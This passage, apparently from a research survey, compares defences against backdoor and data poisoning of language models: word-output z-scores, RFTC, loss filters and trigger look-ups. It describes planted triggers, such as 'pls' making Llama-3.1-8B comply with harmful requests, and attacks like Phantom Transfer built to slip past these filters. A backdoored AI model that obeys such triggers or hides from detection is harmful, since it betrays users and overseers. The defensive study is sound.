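An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned examples regardless of the dataset's size, so the suspect output can be very rare. In the following invented example, a dataset has 200,000 examples, and the suspect output occurs in 200 of them (0.1%), of which 100 are poisoned and contain the trigger "tq". The last column gives the exact binomial probability of a result at least this lopsided if the word is unrelated to the output.

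| Prompt word | Examples with the word | Of those, with the suspect output | z | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tq" | 100 | 100 | 316 | 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| A word seen twice | 2 | 2 | 44.7 | 1 in a million |
| A word seen once | 1 | 1 | 31.6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A word seen ten times | 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 1 in 100 |
| A common word | 1,000 | 5 | 4.0 | 4 in 1,000 |

The trigger still has by far the highest score, but a word seen once can score 31.6, well above the Z-defence's lowest possible cut-off of about 18. If 50,000 words occur once in the data, about 50 of them will get this score by chance. As with rare labels, the exact probability is a better guide than the score.

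Ranking by z-score works if the defender knows which output to suspect, but fails completely if they have to try every phrase in the responses. A word and a phrase that each occur only once, in the same example, score 447, above the trigger's 316. Most long responses contain some phrase that occurs nowhere else, so up to 50,000 examples could rank above the poison. The chance of such a pairing is 1 in 200,000, which is far from significant in an exact test that corrects for the number of pairs tested.

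With 28,000 possible words on each side, there are 784 million word pairs, and scoring prompt words against three-word phrases gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs. Even so, the number of occurrences needed to detect a trigger rises only slightly. For an output with a base rate of 0.1%, a word that always occurs with it passes a Bonferroni-corrected test at the 0.01 level after 4 occurrences when scoring word pairs and 7 when scoring three-word phrases. A word tied to one of two balanced labels needed 22.

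Computing power limits the search more. A prompt with 20 different words and a response with 100 different phrases contain 2,000 pairs, so the 200,000 examples contain up to 400 million, which is manageable. Pre-training text usually has no division into prompt and response. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, pairing every token with the next 100 would produce about 10 trillion pairs.

The harder problem is that responses are supposed to depend on prompts. Questions that mention Paris get answers that mention France, and in translation data nearly every source word corresponds to a word in the output. These correlations are statistically significant even without poisoning. In sentiment data, a few hundred words like "awful" predict the label, but in a generative dataset most content words predict something in the response.

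### What researchers have tried on the training data

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the Z-defence, or any similar filter based on word-output correlation, on instruction-tuning or pre-training data. The nearest experiments each use only part of the method.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that divides each word's count in the suspect data by its count in a reference dataset and flags examples containing words with unusually high ratios. The filter ignores how the responses relate to the prompts. The reference was either standard Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning set, or a clean version of the poisoned data, which a real defender would not have.

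| Dataset | Reference | Poison caught | Clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with the trigger "BadMagick" | Alpaca | 100% | 0.0% |
| Examples that teach a Hitler persona | Clean version | 100% | 0% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes | Clean version | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom Transfer, four subjects | Alpaca | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Phantom Transfer, four subjects | Clean version | 4.3–5.4% | Not given |

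The 3.6% comes from a separate clean dataset. An invented string like "BadMagick" is easy to find in this way, just as Z-TOKEN easily finds "tq". Phantom Transfer, the attack the paper introduces, leaves almost nothing to count. Draganov and colleagues told a language model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary prompts concisely. They then deleted every response that mentioned the subject or showed detectable fondness for it. Models trained on the remaining responses still came to favour the subject. The filter mostly reacted to things like code formatting.

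In one version of the attack, which uses a trigger, the training prompts have a faint pro-Reagan tone and the responses a faint pro-Catholic one. Mentioning Reagan to the trained model then makes it more likely to name Catholicism as its favourite religion. Filtering removed explicit references to Reagan from the training data, so the trigger word never or almost never appears there, and a z-score can't detect it.

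*Counting words in outputs.* Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, look for the attacker's repeated output instead of the trigger. Their method, RFTC, has two stages:

1. A small trusted model answers each prompt. The defender splits the training response into sentences and measures how many of each sentence's word pairs also occur in the small model's answer. If the worst sentence scores below 10%, the example is suspicious.
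2. The defender represents each suspicious response by its words, giving more weight to words that few other responses contain, and groups the responses with k-means. Poisoned responses share the attacker's text, so they form tight groups. The defender keeps the loosest group and deletes the others.

On two Chinese-English translation sets and a question-answering set, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, RFTC caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples in the main experiments and deleted almost no clean ones. The attack success rate on Llama-2-7B fell to zero for rare words, combinations of interjections and the Syntactic template. Because RFTC counts words in the output, it doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, which is an advantage over Z-TOKEN when the attacker wants the model to produce a fixed text.

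RFTC's first stage matters when few examples are poisoned. In a sample of 10,000 translations with 1% poison, word clustering without that stage deleted 23% to 44% of the clean examples, depending on the trigger. The full method deleted none, but it missed about a third of the rare-word poison. RFTC suits tasks with a narrow range of correct answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judging responses to open-ended prompts is still difficult. They say He and colleagues' z-score method needs a lot of computation, but they did not run it. That criticism applies more to the parsing in Z-TREE than to counting words.

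*Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a study of language models trained on DNA, comes closest to counting triggers against outputs in a pre-training corpus. It counts how often each six-letter token follows each other one. For example, AAAAAA follows about 1.6 of every 1,000 natural occurrences of ATATAT. It also divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of natural occurrences of the trigger's last token. This ratio, k/c in the notation used earlier, is small for a common trigger word, which lowers the word's z-score. The paper uses these counts to study how much poisoned data each trigger needs, not to filter the data.

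*SCOUT* (2025) measures how much removing a token lowers the model's score for a target class, then combines each token's results across the training examples of that class. It therefore needs class labels, as the Z-defence does.

### Filters based on loss, perplexity and oddness

Most filters for generative training data flag examples that are hard to learn or look strange. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) deletes the examples with the highest loss, because its poisoned examples have wrong labels or were chosen to be hard for a similar model. Anti-backdoor learning does the reverse and treats an unusually low loss as the sign of poison. Part of the difference comes from when the loss is measured. According to the 2023 paper, poisoned examples also have a low loss after too much training, and all examples have a high loss after too little.

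*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried the same filter on 10,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned to teach Llama-7B to refuse. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about what random deletion would remove. The paper suggests that new refusals are easy to learn for a model already trained to refuse some requests. Counting how often each word appears with a refusal might work better, because refusals are easy to recognise. If refusals made up 2% of the data and one word occurred in all 100 poisoned prompts and nowhere else, that word would score 70 for refusal.

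*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) applies a deletion test like ONION's to program code, but combines the results across the whole training set to pick the few most influential tokens. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a ready-made quality classifier rated every poisoned pre-training text as low quality, but the attack was not designed to be stealthy.

Poisoned text that reads normally is much harder for such filters to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset and tested three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations found none of the poison. *GradSentry* (2026) examines each example's gradient, meaning how training on that example would change the model, rather than comparing texts. It scores how evenly the gradient's strength is spread over different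 directions. Because it scores each example separately, it doesn't need enough poison to form a cluster.

### Looking up triggers in the finished model

Hughes and colleagues report that a simple token look-up recovered planted triggers when three gradient-based methods for optimising prompts did not. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position used in training. They then ranked the candidates by how often the model showed the bad behaviour. Unlike the z-score, which measures how often an output follows a word in the training data, the look-up measures how often the model produces that output when the word is in the prompt.

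The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "pls" made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests. Some of these first-place rankings are weak evidence, though. In one Qwen3-4B model trained to call harmful messages safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another, trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high success rate shows only that the behaviour can be elicited, which doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger. To identify planted triggers, they measure how far a candidate reduces the model's reliance on the weights behind its normal behaviour. This test removed most of the false candidates.

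The comparison with prompt optimisation is also uneven, because the look-up's candidate list always included the trigger. The main optimiser, GCG, had to construct a five-token string and was set to produce responses that begin "Sure, here is", so it found general ways to defeat the model's refusals. A defender would have to test the whole vocabulary. A random 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 151,665 would include a given single-token trigger only 16% of the time, and a list of single tokens would not include a trigger phrase of several tokens.

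*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights, without running the model. One of the trigger's tokens often ranks first. But an attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor.

A defender who has both the data and the model could use word counts to shorten the look-up. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, while testing only the 50 highest-scoring words from the training data on the same prompts takes 7,500. The look-up would also help judge words like "Paris", since inserting one into an unrelated prompt shouldn't make a clean model misbehave.
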